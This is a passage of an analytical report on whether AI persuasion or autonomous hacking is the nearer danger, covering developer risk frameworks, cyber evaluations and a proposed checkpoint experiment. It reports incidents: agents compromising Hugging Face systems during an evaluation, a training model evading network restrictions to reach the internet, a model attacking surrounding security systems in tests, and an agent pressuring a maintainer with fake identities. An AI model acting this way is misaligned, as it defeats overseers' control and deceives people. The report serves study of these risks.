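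Developers are nevertheless building tools that could serve either purpose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) train research agents with simulated people so that the agents work better with human colleagues. They also use rubrics that match experts' preferences to improve the agents' writing. Their aim is cooperation, but a trainer could reward the same kind of agent for getting a simulated colleague to agree.

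Models could also become more persuasive without anyone aiming for it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than any that Hackenburg and colleagues got from their reward model. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, since the two versions were thought to be the same size. Outsiders don't know which part of that training caused the gain. Claim density may be part of the explanation, since the newer version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to give information. If users prefer detailed answers and a developer trains on those preferences, the model may become more persuasive as a side effect.

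Training on user approval could also work against persuasion. A model that learned to tell people what they want to hear, as Barnes feared, might avoid challenging firm opinions and so change fewer minds in a debate. But it might also earn more trust, and people who trust it could later accept its advice on subjects where they have no firm opinion. Short political conversations between strangers would show the first effect but probably miss the second.

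## Which of the two abilities have developers and governments come to treat as the nearer danger?

Developers mostly treat autonomous work, especially hacking, as the nearer danger. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a source of severe harm in April 2025, and in September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, set a threshold for persuasion, but still calls it exploratory. European rules still list manipulation as a risk, but have so far had little effect on how companies test for it.

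### OpenAI's early ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. OpenAI originally tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and model autonomy. It rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, and could release the model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

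OpenAI at first treated persuasion as the nearer danger. In August 2024, its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three risk categories low. The card also reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on a test of the actions a model would need to copy itself elsewhere or acquire resources. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that OpenAI rated its next family of models medium for persuasion too, and that their arguments were about as convincing as people's.

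OpenAI's autonomy rating first reached "medium" with o3-mini in early 2025, about half a year after its persuasion rating did. OpenAI attributed this to better coding and research engineering in the model, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The ratings are consistent with persuasion having led autonomy, and with training on checkable tasks reducing that lead. But OpenAI defined "medium" separately for each category, so the same rating in both didn't mean a model was equally good at both.

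### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if its risk meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and tests must be able to follow the danger closely. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to repair by any feasible means.

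OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations.

Difficulty of measurement alone is a doubtful reason for leaving persuasion out, because researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. But they measured its effect on opinions, signatures and small donations, not on harms as severe as thousands of deaths. The other criteria are harder for persuasion to meet. A false story that swings an election could do great damage, but propagandists could already spread false stories in 2021, and opponents usually have time to answer them. The finding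 that most changes of opinion fade within ten months also supports OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected strongly to the change. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also noted that OpenAI had left it off its second list, the Research Categories. Fortune (2025) quotes a milder reading from Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

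Zvi's point about the second list is more damaging. OpenAI created the Research Categories for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Failing the criteria therefore explains why persuasion isn't a tracked category, but not why OpenAI left it out of the Research Categories too. The company also had a commercial reason to drop persuasion, which was already rated medium. Under the old rules, a high rating after safeguards would have blocked a release. There is no evidence that this was the motive, and OpenAI removed the low and medium levels from every category at the same time.

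### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

The second version has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical level largely describes autonomous work. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

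| Model | Date | Persuasion | Model autonomy | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Borderline medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | Early 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | No longer tracked | Split up | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | No longer tracked | Split up | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No longer tracked | Split up | Critical |

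OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts. It still tracks self-improvement, while the other two are Research Categories, including the ability to carry out long attacks without human direction. It rated o3 and o4-mini, the first models under the new rules, below High in all three tracked categories. It later described its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but still below High.

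The February 2026 date marks when OpenAI became concerned enough to apply the "high" cybersecurity rating, not when it confirmed that a model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and applied the rating because it couldn't rule it out.

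The evidence for Astra was stronger. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI again said only that it couldn't rule out the higher level. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in the firm's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

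The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on defending computer systems. OpenAI's measures on persuasion are mainly usage rules and investigations, which don't hold back a model's development in this way.

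Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August. But OpenAI still used the cyber thresholds from April 2025 when it assessed Astra.

### Google's threshold and the return of manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its rules. The company sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless developers add protections. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the new level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. That wording leaves a lot to judgment. For example, the contests with debaters found an average shift of nearly 14 points on British policy questions, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is substantial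 or whether the stakes are high.

Google tests models for manipulation with human participants. In the method Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group gets material without AI, another talks to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and the third talks to a model without that instruction. The researchers then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. They assess both whether manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. Measuring both matters because a highly persuasive model might seldom manipulate anyone unless told to.

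Google described the threshold as exploratory in the same post. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, dates the latest version of the framework to 17 April 2026. In that version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Adding a threshold doesn't mean that any model has crossed it, so Google's record gives no date to compare with OpenAI's cyber levels.

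OpenAI has also begun listing manipulation as a risk again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Legal duties probably explain the change better than a new view of the danger, because OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It prefers to look for misuse after release instead of testing models beforehand.

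The document sets out three tiers of ability for cyber offence but none for manipulation. It also sets out three for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of these exploratory. Cybersecurity is therefore much better defined than autonomy in general, and a "Critical" rating for hacking shouldn't be read as a rating for all kinds of long autonomous work.

### Attacks on a practice network

Independent tests provide a check on the companies' ratings. The UK AI Security Institute built an exercise called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network and work through 32 steps. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the institute estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours for the exercise.

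Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder. With so few runs, this difference doesn't show that either model is better. The 95% intervals are about 11% to 60% for Mythos and about 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5. Both models completed an average of about 22 steps with a limit of 100 million tokens, and their performance was still improving with more tokens.

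The UK AI Security Institute also sets shorter tasks that each test one hacking skill. It found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, while no model could complete any of them before April 2025. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had yet completed a second network exercise, which simulates an industrial control system.

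A 30% success rate would be unacceptable in an employee, but an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. This helps explain how agents can be dangerous at hacking while still failing many of the ordinary research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. However, a real attacker wouldn't get five equal chances, because the first failure might alert the target. The exercise had no active defenders or security monitoring, and it didn't penalise actions that would have set off alarms.

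Restrictions on the leading models may also protect people for only a limited time. The institute found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, got as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

### Agents on real systems

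The incidents of 2026 showed that the danger extends beyond simulations. In July, agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said that Astra wasn't involved and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the incident and Astra's early results as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

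In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an OpenAI policy statement. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Such incidents depend on a model's behaviour as well as its ability. After the July attack, OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. A higher cyber rating therefore doesn't by itself make an incident more likely, but it does mean that an incident could do more damage.

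OpenAI's announcements since October have kept the same emphasis. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, the company said it was bringing in four outside organisations, including METR, to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains and monitors models from training to release.

On 30 November OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, from РБК-Україна, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, and the first test would be whether they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. Altman, who in 2023 had singled out persuasion as the ability that would arrive early, wrote that the limits were needed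 to keep people in control of the future. A model might weaken that control by persuading its supervisors to relax it, but the report mentions no threshold for persuasion.

### Persuasion inside an attack

An agent that works alone may still need a person's agreement. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program, but the maintainer refused.

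One refusal can't show how often such pressure would work. The attempt also called for a different skill from the one in the contests with debaters, where the persuader argued about policy and the listener had nothing to lose by agreeing. A maintainer has good reason to be suspicious of strangers, because accepting a bad change may harm everyone who uses the program.

The case does show that persuasion and autonomous work can be parts of one danger. The definition of long-range autonomy in OpenAI's second framework includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", meaning attacks that work by deceiving or pressuring people. If the maintainer had given in and the agent had then compromised the program, a developer would probably have counted the result as evidence of cyber ability. Better persuasion could thus help a model reach a cyber threshold without being counted as persuasion.

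### Why threshold dates are weak evidence of ability

OpenAI's rating for hacking rose to Critical, while its last rating for persuasion was medium. But OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, before most of the research that found models beating skilled human persuaders, so its ratings don't show whether its models became more persuasive after that.

Hacking also fits the definition of harm better than persuasion does. A single attack on a hospital network or a power company can cause deaths and costs that investigators can trace to it. The effects of an influence campaign are spread over millions of conversations, and nobody can say which voters would have chosen differently without it. Even the lower threshold in OpenAI's governance framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, refers to a single incident, so a model could be more persuasive than any living politician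 and still not meet it.

Hacking is also easier to test than persuasion. A program can confirm that an attack worked, so a company can run hundreds of challenges on each new model, while a persuasion test needs new human participants every time. OpenAI wants evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, which gives it another reason to prefer automated ones. Automatic checking also makes hacking suitable for RLVR, so developers are likely to notice progress soonest in the skills that this training improves most.

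The dates are more useful for following one ability over time. OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity rose from low in early 2025 to Critical in September 2026. OpenAI changed its scale during that period, but the results from Irregular and the UK institute support a large rise in ability. There is no similar series of ratings for persuasion.

Developers may be right to worry more about autonomous work, even if models remain further ahead of people at persuasion. An agent that breaks into a critical system can do lasting damage within hours, and it needs to succeed only once. A persuasive chatbot would usually have to win over many people to do comparable harm.

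## What evidence would show that the order has reversed?

Danger ratings can't settle the order of the two abilities, so it needs tests of its own. Those tests depend on what "ahead" means, and people use the word in at least four ways:

- Beating professionals first: the ability that first exceeded skilled people under comparable conditions is ahead.
- Improving faster: the ability that gains more in a year is ahead.
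- Reliability: the ability that works more consistently from one attempt to the next is ahead.
- Real use: the ability that accomplishes more outside experiments is ahead.

The same model can be ahead at persuasion in one sense and at autonomous work in another.

### Points and hours share no unit

Faster growth in task length than in persuasive effect would not by itself show that the order has reversed. Suppose that in one year a model's persuasive effect rises from 7 points to 9, a 29% increase, while its 50% time horizon rises from one hour to eight. The elite debaters in the contests averaged about 8 points, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the model would go from beating 8% of them to beating 92%. Yet it might still be behind most engineers, who can usually finish an eight-hour job.

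The slopes also depend on how each ability is measured, so a steeper line on one chart is not evidence about the order. Plotting task length in minutes instead of hours makes its line 60 times steeper without any change in the model. Persuasion scores also have a ceiling, while tasks can always get longer. On a 100-point scale, a listener who starts at 80 can move up by at most 20 points.

### Three possible common scales

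The most natural scale for comparing persuasion with autonomous work is the share of professionals that a model surpasses. For persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, and none exceeded the AI's average. The highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4 points below that average.

The scale stops at 100%, so it can't measure progress beyond that. It also exaggerates small changes when professionals are nearly equal, as in the example above. It's much harder to use for autonomous work. The debaters' 1,030 conversations in the first experiment took roughly 240 hours, while ranking 50 engineers on ten week-long tasks would take 20,000 hours and cost $3 million at $150 an hour.

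Another scale is the cost of equal results, which METR's expenditure horizon already uses for one research problem. If an agent can keep trying until a reviewer accepts its work, the average cost of one success is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate.

Suppose an attempt costs $20, checking it takes half an hour of a $150-an-hour engineer's time, and the agent succeeds 35% of the time. Each attempt then costs $95 including checking, and each success costs about $270. An engineer who needs six hours to do the same task costs $900, so the agent is much cheaper even though it fails about two times in three.

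Cost depends on more than ability, however. A canvasser on £140 an hour cost about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, or £4.70 per point of opinion change. A debater on £30 an hour, with a typical bonus of £8.50, cost about £1.90 per point, not counting preparation, though the debaters weren't two and a half times as persuasive. AI also looks cheap at persuasion partly because nobody has to check what it tells people. At two minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims in a typical conversation would take 74 minutes, about five times as long as the conversation.

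The third scale compares each ability with what a general index of capability predicts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe how to build such an index at the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark can only compare models in its middle range, because very weak models all score 0% and very strong ones all score 100%. Models that score in the middle of two benchmarks link them, so a chain of benchmarks can cover a much wider range. A method of this kind can be written as

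score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D)),

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases.

Researchers could then work out how persuasion and task length rose with C in older models, use those trends to predict both for a new model, and see which result is further above its prediction. Suppose the new model's persuasive effect is 1.5 points below the prediction, and older models typically missed theirs by 1 point. Suppose also that its task length is one doubling above the prediction, and older models typically missed by half a doubling. Dividing each gap by the typical miss gives −1.5 for persuasion and +2 for autonomous work, which are at least in the same unit.

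Those numbers would show a change in the relationship, but not which ability is stronger. If every older model had been far better at persuasion than at autonomous work, the prediction would already include that lead. The index is also biased towards programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found faster progress. Because the index is built largely from checkable tests, training on checkable tasks (RLVR) raises both the index and the persuasive effect predicted from it. A model could then seem to have fallen behind at persuasion even if it persuades listeners as much as before.

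The share of professionals a model surpasses is expensive to measure, but it is closest to what people usually mean by the order of the two abilities. Cost is useful for checking whether the order matters in practice. The index is better for spotting an unusual model than for ranking the two abilities.

### What would confirm or refute a reversal

In this table, a reversal means that autonomous work is ahead of persuasion.

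| Meaning of "ahead" | Confirms a reversal | Refutes it | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating professionals first | Agents beat engineers at long jobs before AI beats skilled persuaders under fair conditions | AI beats skilled persuaders under fair conditions first | AI wins a typing contest, while agents have only a long 50% horizon |
| Improving faster | Successive models gain more on engineers than on persuaders | They gain at least as much on persuaders | Task length doubles while opinion change stays flat |
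| Reliability | Agents match an engineer's result in a larger share of attempts than AI matches a persuader's | The share is larger for persuasion | The 50% horizon grows but the 80% horizon doesn't |
| Real use | Agents' unaided work is worth more than the decisions that AI changes | The changed decisions are worth more | Spending on both rises |

Later success by agents would narrow or close the gap with persuasion, but it wouldn't change which professionals AI beat first. That order could reverse only if the record were corrected, for example if canvassers turned out to beat the same models in spoken conversation and engineers had already been losing to agents. A long time horizon wouldn't show that agents had beaten engineers, because a model that finishes half of all week-long jobs hasn't beaten an engineer who finishes nearly all of them. Fair tests would give engineers and agents the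 same jobs and budgets, with reviewers who don't know who did the work. They would also let professional persuaders speak or use prepared text, as they do in their normal work.

To compare rates of improvement, researchers need successive models, the same pool of listeners and a measure that hasn't reached its ceiling. A ceiling may already be limiting measured persuasion. AI's lead over people was 8.7 points among listeners whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile, but 3.7 at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listeners who already agreed may have had less room to move. Future tests could recruit people who start out opposed. Even a clear difference in rates would show only that one ability is catching up with the other, so it wouldn't establish that the order has reversed.

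Reliability is easier to measure in code, since an evaluator can run an agent on the same task eight times and count the successes. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in METR's tests for the length of task it could complete 50% of the time, but the length it could complete 80% of the time was about the same as for older models, so the gain in task length came without much more reliability.

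Listeners vary so much that even a large average lead in persuasion produces only a small advantage in any one conversation. If individual results have a standard deviation of about 21.5 points, a 6-point lead means that AI moves its listener further than a debater moves a similar listener only about 58% of the time. This individual result is the relevant one for someone who has to persuade a particular official. The results look steadier when averaged over many listeners, with AI ahead on all ten policy issues by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

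There is more evidence about real use for autonomous work than for persuasion. OpenAI reports that its researchers at the 90th percentile of use ran $23,000 worth of agent time a day in October, 105% more than in September. That shows demand but not finished work, and Naam argues that real tasks go much worse than benchmarks suggest. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but counting conversations wouldn't show how many votes changed. A field experiment could measure this by randomly assigning which voters receive AI messages. It would also have to establish what those messages replaced, since a chatbot that replaces an equally effective leaflet doesn't change any additional votes.

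### Testing one model before, during and after training

None of these comparisons would show whether RLVR caused a reversal. The most informative experiment would compare saved copies of one model, called checkpoints, from before, during and after RLVR.

Researchers would start with an open model that can already hold a conversation and use tools. They would train one copy on software tasks that tests can check, and another on open-ended requests, with a reward model scoring that copy's answers. They could follow the comparison of prompts and rewards by Yin and colleagues. Both copies should get equal computing power, because otherwise one might be more persuasive only because it had more training.

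Testing both copies halfway and at the end, along with their shared starting point, gives five versions of the model. Each would do three things:

- talk with randomly assigned people who rate their agreement before and afterwards
- attempt new agentic tasks that a program can check
- attempt judgment tasks, which experts would grade without knowing which version did the work.

The halfway checkpoints would show when the abilities diverge. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the models' chat scores separated after about a third of the training, while their mathematics and coding scores stayed close together. Training on 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain on checkable tasks, but chat scores kept improving as the number of chat prompts grew. The same number of prompts may therefore help one copy more than the other, and a single test at the end could miss this.

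If the software-trained copy becomes much better at checkable tasks while its persuasiveness stays the same, RLVR is narrowing or reversing persuasion's lead. If the copy becomes less persuasive than it was at the start, the training is weakening persuasion. If both copies end up equally persuasive, any further reinforcement learning would probably have the same effect on persuasion.

Results on the judgment tasks would show how far the gain in autonomous work extends. If scores rose only on checkable tasks, that would match the weakness that Kinniment and colleagues found in released models. Having professionals take all three tests would also help, because comparing checkpoints alone can't show which ability is ahead.

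### How many listeners would it need?

A 1.5-point difference is a sensible target, since it's roughly what a model might gain by making 30 claims in a conversation instead of 20. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of the unrestricted AI with the slowed one shows how precise such a test can be. The difference was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 5.5, so its standard error was

(5.5 − 2.8) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.69.

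For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points with the usual 5% significance test, the standard error has to be

1.5 / (1.96 + 0.84) = 0.54.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a test with the same balance of groups would need about 1.65 times as many conversations.

Turning this into a number per checkpoint requires an assumption about the size of the groups. The slowed AI held 1,396 conversations, and the unrestricted AI held 6,489 across two experiments. If half of those were in the experiment with the slowed AI, the published interval implies a standard deviation σ of about 21.5 points per conversation. With equal groups, the number needed for each version of the model is

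n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1.5² ≈ 3,200.

The estimate falls to about 2,300 if the unrestricted group was only as large as the slowed one, and rises to 3,800 if all 6,489 conversations count.

Five versions would need about 16,000 conversations, fewer than the 18,978 that Hackenburg and colleagues collected. Paying listeners £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £64,000. Correcting for four planned comparisons between versions would raise the number of conversations needed to about 23,000.

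These figures assume that the new listeners vary as much as the old ones, that the analysis also adjusts for their initial opinions, and that conversations are roughly independent. They also leave out variation between training runs. If the researchers trained each copy only once, a difference could come from luck in the training run, and adding listeners wouldn't reveal that. Several runs of each kind would be better. Yin and colleagues' runs on a small model took only about three hours each on eight chips, but agentic training on a model large enough for long tasks would take far more computing.

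Finding no change could also be informative. With a standard error of 0.54, an observed difference of zero would have an interval from about −1.05 to 1.05, which would rule out a gain or loss of 1.5 points.

Lasting influence would be much harder to test. About 14% of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up, typically ten months later. If a 1.5-point difference between checkpoints faded at the same rate, only 0.2 points would remain, and detecting that would take more than 160,000 conversations per checkpoint.

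The judgment tasks need fewer attempts but more expensive graders. Detecting a rise in the share of acceptable work from 20% to 30% would take about 290 graded attempts per version. At half an hour per attempt, experts would spend about 730 hours grading the five versions. The researchers would also need many different tasks, since grading 290 attempts at one problem would show only how well the model handles that problem.

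### What could distort the result

GPT-5's results differed greatly under two instructions, which suggests that the instruction given to the model could decide the outcome. Tests at each checkpoint should use at least two instructions, chosen before any data are collected.

Refusals can look like a loss of skill, but excluding conversations in which the model refuses could also bias the comparison, since it might refuse mainly on issues where it would have been least convincing. Researchers could report the effect with refusals included, and separately report it for issues on which no version of the model refuses.

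To account for reply length, each version needs one test with natural replies and one with matching limits on words and speed. The first would show how persuasive the version is in practice, and the second whether it also argues better. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, length and formatting didn't explain most of the chat-trained model's advantage. Its score on one chat test, when adjusted for both, was still 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for the mathematics-trained model.

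Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning at run time by testing every version of a model twice, once with the same limit on reasoning and once with no limit. In conversations, they would also have to make every version reply after the same delay, because a slower reply might annoy the listener.

Tests of both autonomous work and persuasion could saturate, the first because they have too few long tasks and the second because the chats are too short for a better persuader to stand out. If every version of the model scores near the top or the bottom, equal scores don't mean equal skill. A pilot study could find tasks that the starting model solves about a quarter of the time, which leaves room for both gains and losses.

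The largest practical obstacle is getting the checkpoints of a leading model, since developers rarely share them. Companies can share some records. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR, in its study of Anthropic, saw test scores for every model the company had built, including three internal ones better than any public model. But sharing existing scores is less risky for a company than letting unreleased models talk to thousands of strangers. Open projects such as Olmo 3 avoid this problem by publishing intermediate checkpoints, though their models may be too weak at long tasks to represent the leading ones.

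Persuasion data can also be hard to obtain. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements but only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share transcripts with outsiders, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because others could use the results attached to them to train persuasive models. Other teams can therefore check the statistics but can't count the claims again in most conversations.

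### Forecasts about the order

Barnes's 2021 estimates are still a good example of how to forecast the order, because they gave a probability that a defined level of persuasion would arrive at least a year before long-horizon planning. Altman's 2023 prediction did not define a level of persuasion.

More recent forecasts mostly cover autonomous work alone. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her January prediction of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she already considered the forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate of about a working week is close to her 40-hour mark, though METR had changed its tasks by then. The forecast was useful because later results could show that it was too low, but it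 did not cover persuasion.

Future data may also be one-sided. OpenAI wants laws that would make AI companies track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Those reports would provide regular evidence about autonomous work, but the laws wouldn't require anyone to measure persuasion.

A useful forecast of the order would include a test for each ability and a deadline. For example, a forecaster could give the probability that, by the end of 2028, agents will match experienced engineers on month-long projects before AI matches experienced negotiators in spoken conversations with real money at stake. Independent reviewers would judge the projects without knowing who had done them, and the negotiators would be free to prepare and speak as they normally do. The forecaster should also state how the forecast will be scored if AI passes neither test by the deadline, or if nobody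 runs one of them.
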